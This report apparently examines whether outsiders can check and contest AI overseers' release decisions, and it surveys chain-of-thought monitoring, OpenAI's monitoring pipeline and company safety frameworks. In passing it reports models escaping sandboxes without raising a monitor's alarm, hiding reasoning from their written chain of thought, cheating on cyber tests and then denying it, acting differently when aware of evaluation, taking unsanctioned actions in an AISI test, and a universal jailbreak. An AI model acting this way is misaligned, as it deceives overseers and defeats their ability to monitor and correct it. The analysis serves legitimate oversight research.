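# Can outsiders check and contest the decisions of those who oversee AI?

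## What overseers ask of AI models and what they record about themselves

AI overseers decide whether and how a developer may train, use or release an AI model, and check what the model does. They include company leaders and safety committees, government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and regulators. They have come to expect models to reason in text that people can read, work under monitors that check their actions, report their own misconduct honestly and behave in tests as they would in use. Overseers also leave records of their own, such as published policies, test reports and rulings. Outsiders have little other evidence for judging whether a company had good reasons to release a model.

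OpenAI's August 2026 post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* contains both sorts of record, and it describes in detail how the company monitors its models. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which review the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should halt the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

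OpenAI gives less detail about its own decisions. It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It cites an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety policy. But it attributes the decisions only to "we", without naming a person or committee. It reports no objection or rejected alternative, and states no measurable result that would let the large run go ahead. Eleven days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported the finding about Astra in much the same form, as a company statement.

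When AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. OpenAI reported that it had dealt with the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that this left the public with only OpenAI's word.

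Overseers are likely to examine a model more closely after it misbehaves. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cyber test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one of the nine transcripts at length and then discusses the other eight. The comparison between models and their overseers is a little uneven, since company staff and official testers read most of a model's logs and the public does not, but someone other than the model still reads them.

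### The standard for models

The demand for readable reasoning goes back largely to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a July 2025 position paper signed by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations. The paper proposed that an automated monitor read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. People or other software could then block the action or investigate it. Models had already revealed such intentions in research settings, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

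The argument that a model will write down its reasoning depends on the design of the Transformer, which nearly all leading models use. While a Transformer produces one token, information moves through its layers in one direction only. For an early layer to use a result from a late layer, the model has to write that result down and read it back. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. Models also learn from human writing, so by default people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues call this the externalized reasoning property, and they claim it only for sufficiently difficult tasks. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, not because it needs to. A monitor can still catch misbehaviour in that text, but innocent-looking text is poor evidence of safety, because the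 model could have done the harmful part of its reasoning without writing it down.

Korbak and colleagues said from the start that the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning was fragile. Training that rewards only correct final answers may let the written reasoning drift away from readable English. New designs may let models reason at length in internal numbers instead of words. Training that puts pressure on the reasoning text may also make it a less faithful guide to how the model reasons. Experiments on training against monitors have since explored this danger.

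The remaining demands come from more varied sources. *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026 by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts to divide the oversight of models into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. An audit is of little use if the model behaves well only when it notices the audit, and an investigation is harder if the model misreports what it did. Developers have written some of these expectations into the published rules they train models on. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells its models not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct them, because current models may hold mistaken beliefs or flawed values that nobody intended. It also asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI has a comparable rulebook, the *Model Spec*,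 and conceded when it published the October 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully follow it.

The best recent evidence on how well models meet the standard comes from AISI's testing of models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Monitorability here means the extent to which monitors can catch a system doing something undesirable. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

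A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives the main measurements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could only solve problems of about six minutes this way. This bears on the externalized reasoning property because fewer tasks now force a model to write out its reasoning, at least in mathematics. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. How often they do this without being told to is unknown.

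AISI also asked models to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, under a monitor that had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The testers used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the figure excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its total. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

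Results on whether models behave consistently under test are mixed at best. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one AISI test, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic's constitution allows this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more worrying figure from Anthropic's own documentation: in 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Results on honest reporting are weaker still. AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

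The decline in monitorability may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to keep their reasoning useful to a monitor improved monitorability across settings, including in models where it had already degraded. The paper leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or a model's deliberate attempts at evasion.

### The records that overseers keep

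Besides what they ask of models, Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with their methods and limitations, and consider those results when deciding what to train and deploy. One of their examples is a company considering a new design whose reasoning people cannot read. If the company deploys the model, it might document that decision too.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with its previous models in its published documentation for GPT-6 Astra, as The Stack noted at the time. Korbak, who was at AISI when the position paper appeared and had since moved to OpenAI, wrote publicly that he was deeply worried by the trend and that chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute. OpenAI had done what the paper asked on measurement, but a reader judging the release would also want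 to know who found the decrease acceptable and why. A week later, *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, called on companies to share evidence about how design and training methods affect monitorability.

A decision record is the set of documents that show what an overseer decided, who decided it, and the evidence and reasons for it. Few documents about AI include all of this, so an outsider usually has to piece the record together from three sources with quite different histories.

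The model card is the oldest kind of disclosure made specifically for AI. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short document that would accompany a trained model and describe its intended uses and its performance across different groups of people. Leading developers now publish a much longer version, the system card, which covers the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. A system card can change after publication. Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added clarifications in a public change log, including that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Anthropic also publishes a periodic Risk Report, which presents arguments about the overall risk of its models and is not tied to any one release. The August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026) has a section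 on review before internal deployment and another in which Claude reviews the risk assessment.

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer says how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish a framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California had also passed a law by then requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

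Regulators' decision records come from administrative law. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to state the basis and purpose of their rules and lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. The European Union's treaties require its institutions to give reasons for their legal acts. For AI, regulators have so far mostly been collecting information they might later use to make decisions. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time a model reaches the market. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that someone outside the company can assess the work.

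The most important decision inside a company is whether to release a model, either to the public or to the company's own staff. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes a fairly typical arrangement. Technical teams run the tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision. The board can reverse it. Anthropic's policy of the same period gave the final decision to its chief executive together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. In both companies, then, the person who makes the final decision on safety also answers for the commercial results. This is ordinary corporate practice, and it gives outsiders a reason to want to see more than the decision itself.

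### Legible and contestable decisions

A decision is legible if its record lets a competent outsider follow how the evidence led to the conclusion. Research on chains of thought uses the word more narrowly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility, whether a reader can follow the text, from coverage, whether the text contains the reasoning the reader needs. Legibility in the sense used here requires both, so a clearly written safety report that leaves out the one failed test would not count as legible.

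A decision is contestable if an outsider can bring a specific challenge that someone must answer and that could change the outcome. A decision can be legible, meaning that outsiders can follow how it was made, without being contestable. Imagine a developer whose red team (testers who try to make a model or its safeguards fail) gets dangerous chemical advice from a new model in 12 of 400 attempts. The developer releases the model anyway and publishes a full account, with the test results, the names of the three people who approved the release and their reason, that two rival models already give the same advice. A university chemist reads the account, tests the rival models and finds that the reason is mistaken, because both leave out the hardest step. She sends her results to the company, but nobody there has to reply, and the model stays on sale.

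Suppose instead that a tribunal had the power to withdraw the model, but the company had published only a sentence stating that the risks were acceptable. The chemist could then take a complaint to the tribunal but would have nothing specific to challenge.

This report uses five questions to assess the records in the following sections. The questions are its own, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them as a set. The first four concern legibility, and the last concerns contestability.

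1. Was the rule stated beforehand? A developer that chooses its danger threshold after seeing the test results can always place it just above them.
2. Is the evidence shown? Without it an outsider has to take the conclusion on trust, as with the final safeguards of GPT-5.5.
3. Are reasons given? Two careful people can look at the same test results and disagree about release, so the results alone do not explain the choice.
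4. Is the decider named? Outsiders need to know whom to question, and whether that person stood to gain from the release.
5. Can an outsider's challenge change the result? If it cannot, a correct objection has no more effect than a mistaken one. cheema, for instance, objected that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of how awareness of a test changes the model's behaviour. The point is specific and Anthropic could answer it, but no rule obliges the company to do so.

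## The arguments for and against one standard for people and machines

AI developers can have a model write out its reasoning and then read all of it. Nobody examines a chief executive or a safety committee this way, and most people would find it strange to try. Philosophers have debated since the late 2010s whether people and machines should meet the same standard of transparency, but the debate began with the worry that the public was asking too much of machines.

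### The dispute over a double standard

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues for a single standard for people and machines. It responds to proposals such as one from a UK House of Lords committee, which held that nobody should deploy an AI system that substantially affects a person's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. This could mean a long delay for deep neural networks, because even their designers cannot follow their workings in detail.

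The argument for one standard starts from the premise that people cannot fully explain their decisions either. A loan officer may react to an applicant's clothes in the first few seconds and cite income afterwards. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable. Zerilli and colleagues add that people still accept human reasons, because justifying an action requires only the beliefs and aims behind it. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, nobody needs to know what happened in her brain. They argue that software can give reasons of this kind too. An insurer's program can show a driver that she would have had the cheapest rate if she had done no more than a tenth of her driving at night. They conclude that the transparency a decision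 needs should depend on its stakes, regardless of whether a person or a machine makes it. They accept that stricter rules for AI would probably be justified if it became much more accurate and less biased than people.

Young (2022) describes a psychological explanation of why the standards differ in practice. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions.

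In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) replied with two arguments for a double standard. One concerns faults. On Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, an automatic system took a false reading from a single sensor and pushed the nose down, and 189 people died. An engineer who wants to prevent the next crash needs to know that the design relied on one sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing is true in a sense, but it leaves this out. Designers can usually inspect and change software at this level, which nobody can do with a brain. This control also gives designers more responsibility for what the software does.

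The other argument is that some systems' decisions cannot be explained by everyday reasons. A network that recognises dogs from 1,200 pixel values may rely on a product of powers and roots of those values that matches no human concept. A second program can translate this formula into ordinary words, but nobody can check that the translation is faithful, so the only explanation left is an account of the system's design.

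Both arguments justify asking more of machines without justifying asking less of people. Günther and Kasirzadeh start from a principle their opponents share, that any decision system, human or algorithmic, should be as transparent as it can be without undue burden. A safety committee cannot publish the workings of its members' brains, but it can keep minutes with little effort.

Hill (2024) argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if people are as opaque as machines, the two cases are not alike. The hidden workings of human minds are fairly stable, similar from person to person, and safe by comparison. No human decision-maker will choose to turn the universe into paper clips, but an AI system might do so by carrying out its instructions in some strange way. Hill adds that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while opaque AI may discriminate in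 new and better hidden ways.

This is probably the best reason for watching models more closely than their overseers, but it is a weaker reason for leaving overseers alone. Other industries have audits and rules on conflicts of interest because executives go wrong in familiar ways (they want the revenue, they trust their own staff, they fear a rival's launch). Hill's own test is how safe a class of deciders is, whether they are people or machines, and a small group that decides whether to release a dangerous model can do far more harm than a loan officer with the same weaknesses.

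Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, questions whether people are as opaque as the argument for a single standard assumes. Defenders of that argument often cite experiments on "choice blindness". Researchers showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive and then, by sleight of hand, gave them the one they had rejected. Most failed to notice and sincerely explained why they had picked it. Peters points out that when the same people were asked to choose again, they kept picking the face they had defended. In a similar study on policy statements, people still held the false attitude a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. A stated reason that is wrong about a past choice can therefore still become a good guide to later ones, because people try to live up to what they have said and others criticise them when they do not. Programs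 that explain AI decisions after the fact do not influence the systems they describe in this way.

A chain of thought is not quite the kind of explanation Peters had in mind, because a model reads its own text as it works and that text can steer what it does next. But Peters's point is a strong argument for overseers to write down their reasons. Suppose a company states in writing that it released a model because rival models already give the same dangerous advice. Anyone who has read that can ask what the company will do when its next model is the first to give such advice. If the company never recorded its reason, outsiders have no commitment to hold it to.

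Others reply that people can understand human decisions even when the decider gives no reasons. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that knowledge of shared social norms makes human decisions easier to understand than those of AI. That seems right for magistrates and bank managers, but there are few settled customs for releasing a model whose reasoning has become harder to monitor. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* points to institutions instead. A client rarely asks a solicitor for every factor behind a piece of advice, but the solicitor works under professional rules and must be ready to explain it. Financial regulators likewise face appeals and scrutiny. On this account, people tolerate opaque human decisions because of the checks around them. An AI company's safety committee hears no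 appeals from the public, so it has a weaker claim to that tolerance.

These arguments don't settle what a stated reason must accurately describe. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, in Internet Policy Review, argues that what matters in law is the quality of the reasons that justify a decision, and that motives remain hidden in the mind. A decision record can work on the same principle. Outsiders need a justification specific enough to test, but they don't need to know what a chief executive privately felt about a launch.

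### Four arguments for parity

Parity, in what follows, is the view that overseers owe others the same openness about their decisions as they demand from models.

The simplest argument for one standard is consistency. If a model must show its reasoning because its actions could do great harm, those who decide to release it should show theirs, because that decision could do the same harm. This follows from Zerilli and colleagues' principle that transparency should match the stakes. But overseers also demand a model's reasoning because its values may be flawed, and they can argue, as Hill does, that this makes the cases different. A developer could also become consistent by demanding less of its models, which would help nobody. The consistency argument therefore does little more than require overseers to explain the relevant difference.

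Error correction is a stronger reason for outside review. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), writing about government decisions on individuals, recommend contestability partly because challenges can expose errors in a whole system as well as in one case. Committees need such challenges because discussion does not reliably weed out bad reasons. In a well-known experiment, people let a stranger push into the queue for a photocopier more readily when the stranger added "because I have to make copies", even though this gave no real reason for going first. Zerilli and colleagues, who cite the study, acknowledge that an office queue is not a high-level committee. Still, a release committee may well accept a justification without looking hard at whether it is a good one, and a competent outsider has less reason to be polite. The argument supports review by someone able to find mistakes, but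 it does not show that everyone must see the evidence.

The argument from power leads to stricter requirements. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Good results are not normally enough to justify it. Those who hold power must also follow proper procedures and have been authorised by the people subject to it. Neither condition means much if nobody can tell whether it is met. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. Even if the town did appoint him, he cannot show it, and Lazar concludes that the attempt to give him authority has failed.

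Lazar's conditions for proper procedure are similar to the five questions. People should know the rules in advance, see the evidence and reasons behind a decision, and be able to challenge it, and an audit trail should link the decision to whoever had the right to make it. Lazar holds that the powerful must be able to explain any decision on demand, though they need not explain every one. The explanation must be in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could use, and it is owed to the whole political community as well as to the people directly affected.

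For most product decisions, a developer can fairly answer that it sells a product and governs nobody, and Lazar makes an exception for choices that are properly a person's own. That answer fails for severe risks. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients never agreed to the model's release and could not have opted out. The argument from power also applies more strongly to people than to models. A regulator holds an office and claims authority, and a large developer comes close in practice, while a model under oversight does neither. On grounds of power alone, overseers may owe the public more than models owe their overseers.

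Affected people also need reasons they can respond to. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that deciders owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using opaque automated systems sometimes violates these duties. The clearest cases involve one decision about one person, such as a refused loan. A company's decision to release an AI system affects millions of people slightly and perhaps a few of them terribly, but it isn't a decision about any one person's case. The argument therefore applies only in part, supporting a right to an answer for those who can show a specific danger to themselves. Otherwise, somebody has to raise objections on the public's behalf.

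### Explanation without challenge

People affected by a decision can get an explanation for it and still have no way to contest it, like the university chemist. A borrower who is refused a loan may understand that her debts were too high under the bank's rule but have no way to show that the bank counted one of them twice.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, observed that American proposals for regulating AI concentrated on rules set in advance and on the governance of whole systems. They argued for adding an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that people get a fair hearing before an authority acts against them. They drew on case studies of existing systems for contesting decisions, and they would extend the right to decisions by private actors, which matters for AI oversight because companies make most of the decisions.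 Later researchers have also tried to build ways to challenge decisions into the technology. *From Stem to Stern* (2024) contrasts the legal right to contest with this "by design" approach, which aims to make systems contestable for developers and end users. Neither approach exactly fits a dispute over a release decision, such as a chemist's objection that a company should never have released a model. The legal right belongs to an individual whom a decision has harmed, and good design lets a user dispute an output.

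A challenge to a decision can come before an explanation and help produce it. In Australia's "Robodebt" affair, an automated system sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits. According to Lazar, the class action against the government revealed that the system had been averaging people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied. The claimants were able to sue without a full account of the system, and they obtained one through the lawsuit. A right to challenge can also improve the record, because an overseer who may have to defend a decision has a motive to write down why it was made.

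Publishing explanations without such a right may achieve very little. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the best-known version of this objection in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), which lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal. They argued that if disclosure reveals wrongdoing and nobody has the power to act on it, the public may simply grow more cynical. An organisation can also disclose so much that readers never find the part that matters. And transparency tends to leave individuals to find the documents, interpret them and work out what to do. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* similarly argues that transparency in explainable AI works only if it meets its audience's information needs, and that technical explanations often do not.

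The objection counts against treating publication as a substitute for accountability. A company can meet the ideal of transparency that Ananny and Crawford criticise by releasing hundreds of pages of test results, even if it answers no letters. But the objection goes too far if it implies that records are useless until someone has formal power over the decider. Journalists, employees, investors and legislators all put pressure on companies without being able to overrule them, and a court or regulator that gains that power later will need evidence from the period before. However, this pressure works slowly and unevenly, and a model can spread in days.

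### How a committee differs from a model

Defenders of a lighter standard for overseers can point to several real differences between people and models.

Researchers can give a model the same task a thousand times, change one word, send a copy to another laboratory and measure its internal activity while it works. No one can rerun a committee's decision this way, because the committee meets once about a given release and its members cannot forget what they decided. This makes written records more important for committees than for models. If a model's reasoning is lost, researchers can often run the task again and get something similar. When a committee does not record its reasons, only its members' recollections remain, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that these would be a poor replacement. The closest alternative to a rerun is to give the same evidence to a second panel that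 does not know what the first one decided.

Unlike machines, people can answer questions under oath and lose their jobs. Zerilli and colleagues rejected this as a reason for asking more of machines. They argued that people need the threat of punishment only because their motives can lead them astray, and that machines have no such motives. That reply is much less convincing now that AISI has caught leading models cheating and then denying it. The threat of punishment does make it reasonable to record less about people's decisions at the time, since someone can ask them for more later. But that requires someone with the authority to investigate, and at least a basic record showing who made the decision.

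Privacy is the only difference between people and machines that is enough to rule out a single standard, and it does so only for some kinds of monitoring. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in a note that people have a right to privacy that machines lack, and that this alone might justify a double standard, but they do not develop the idea. Developers inspect a model's internal activity at every token. Comparable inspection of an employee would be outrageous even if it were possible, and reading all of an executive's messages would be hard to defend without grounds for suspicion. People have a weaker claim to privacy over decisions they make in an official role, and Anthropic's plan to log people as well as models suggests that some monitoring at work is acceptable. A record can also name the executive who approved a release and leave out the junior testers, who might otherwise face harassment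 for work they were told to do.

Companies also have trade secrets. Lazar lists secrecy as one of three causes of opacity in computer systems, along with complexity and the inscrutability of machine learning. Lazar's example of secrecy is COMPAS, a tool that informs decisions about pretrial detention in the United States and whose owner does not disclose its algorithm. A developer has a legitimate interest in hiding its training methods from competitors, but much less in hiding who approved a release or which threshold they applied. Where the reasons for a decision do depend on a secret, a reviewer bound to confidentiality can read them. Most of a model's logs are also read only in confidence. If that counts as oversight of the model, confidential review can count as oversight of the people who release it, provided the reviewer is independent of them.

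Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. A full account of how testers obtained instructions for a chemical weapon would help anyone who wanted to make one. This limits who may see the evidence, but the developer still has a duty to have it. The developer can publish how many attempts succeeded and how serious the results were, and show the transcripts only to people with the expertise and clearance to read them. But a developer that redacts its own documents can use the danger as an excuse to remove embarrassing failures along with hazardous instructions, so someone else has to check what it has removed.

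The last objection is that publicity may make committee members less candid. If they expect the world to read their minutes, they may stop voicing doubts, or voice them only off the record. The size of this effect is an empirical question, but the problem is not unique to people. Korbak and colleagues describe much the same danger when they warn about training pressure on models' chains of thought. In both cases, readers should avoid rewarding text merely for looking good. For a committee, that suggests keeping discussions and drafts confidential for some time while publishing the decision and the reasons the committee is prepared to stand by. The objection does not justify withholding those final reasons, since a committee that would be embarrassed to state its grounds probably should not act on them.

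### Equal function

Except for privacy, these differences affect how overseers should open their decisions to scrutiny, not whether they should. The defensible version of parity is equal function. Readable reasoning from a model lets a competent reader other than the model notice a mistake or a bad intention in time to do something about it. An overseer's decision record should make the same thing possible, in whatever form suits people and organisations. It does not have to be a transcript or be fully public.

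This allows different degrees of openness on the five questions. A developer can nearly always publish its rule in advance, say who decides, by name or office, and give at least a summary of the reasons, but it may have to keep some of the evidence confidential. Confidential review can adequately replace publication only if the reviewer can choose what to examine and can publish a conclusion the developer dislikes. Decisions with higher stakes should require more openness and review, as Zerilli and colleagues proposed. For example, a developer needs a thorough record of its decision to release a model that might help to make weapons, but hardly needs one for a small update to a chatbot's tone.

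It is harder to give outsiders a matching power to intervene. OpenAI's staff can halt a model that sets off an alarm, and that power is what makes monitoring the model worthwhile. An outside check on the company need not work as fast, but it does need some power to delay or reverse a release. The university chemist, for instance, needs a reviewer not chosen by the company who can read the dangerous transcripts, tell her whether her objection holds, and have the release suspended if it does. She does not need to see the transcripts herself.

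## What the published safety frameworks commit developers to

If a developer promises outside review of its models or limits its own freedom to release them, it normally does so in its safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all make some commitments of this kind, but each company wrote its own framework and can rewrite it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls voluntary, took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

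OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as under way. In November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards at each stage, from sandboxes during research to protections against misuse after release.

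### Where the companies draw their lines

OpenAI's framework covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harms (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches Critical if it introduces a danger without precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, this includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing a Critical model, even if it never plans to release it.

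For Critical abilities, the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the bluntest instruction in either company's policy, but it is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI writes the standard itself, and the clause does not require it to publish the standard or get an outsider's agreement. It is also unclear what should happen to a model that may have reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI continued with smaller training runs after it determined on August 7, 2026, that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it expected to update it before any model reached that threshold. It announced the rewrite between those two dates.

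Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns AI that automates research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. For each threshold, the policy lists the measures Anthropic plans to take and a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone. For instance, once AI can automate research, Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should show that even malicious insiders with full access could do little to help cause a catastrophe. That would probably require controls on the chief executive too. Anthropic itself plans to do more security research, monitoring and testing at that point, but it doesn't promise to meet the standard it recommends.

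Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic puts a number on how much a model must help an attacker to reach its thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry requires "meaningful" extra help for a novice who wants to make a known weapon. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a system that can "significantly help" people with something like an undergraduate science degree. Two honest evaluators could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model meets either threshold. Both companies do fix some of their baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world with nothing better than the AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a company could compare each model with the last one and find only a small increase in help every time.

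Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most quantitative. Its models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in pace, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration. A doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen can count. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make three times better use of it, the gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two, so progress would have doubled only if a single year brought a gain of roughly 81-fold. Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest pace it saw over at least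 three model generations before that help mattered.

OpenAI sets a higher threshold for the same danger. It classifies a model as Critical for self-improvement if the model acts as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, now at version 3.1, sets thresholds called critical capability levels. In the 2025 versions, the company planned early-warning tests to alert it before a model reached one, and internal governance bodies reviewed the response. If a model posed a serious danger to the public that safeguards did not contain, Google DeepMind aimed to inform governments. It also described some of its measures as recommendations for the industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers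 did. Anthropic took much the same position in 2026.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It elects the majority of Anthropic's directors, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for selling its shares to the public.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
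| Wording of thresholds | Four descriptions of dangerous abilities or uses | Two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who can overrule | The board and the Trust hear of decisions afterwards; they must approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk | The board can reverse a decision |
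| What the company must publish | A Risk Report every three to six months, and separate analyses of much more capable or riskier models | Test results and the reasoning for the decision, at major releases |
| What it may redact | Legal, commercial, dangerous or private material, among other things; it must disclose that each cut exists | Material whose release would harm safety or intellectual property, among other things |
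| When outside review is compulsory | When a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", or when the Trust asks | Never automatically; OpenAI arranges outside tests where it finds them warranted and feasible |
| How it logs changes | A change log, an archive of old versions and some marked-up comparisons | A change log in an appendix |

### How Anthropic's Risk Reports work

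A Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly available model and any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It also covers other internal models if Anthropic determines that they pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must set out the threats it considered, its test results, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

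Anthropic must also discuss in these reports notable cases in which its practice departed from what it had described before. If it began using a risky model internally between two reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. These duties can bring out embarrassing facts. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapon requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its own February verdict (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

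Specialists inside the company draft the report, and other staff look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and this criticism, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for deploying or developing models. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust.

When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. For an internal model, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. Staff could therefore use such a model for a month or more before the public learned how Anthropic had judged it.

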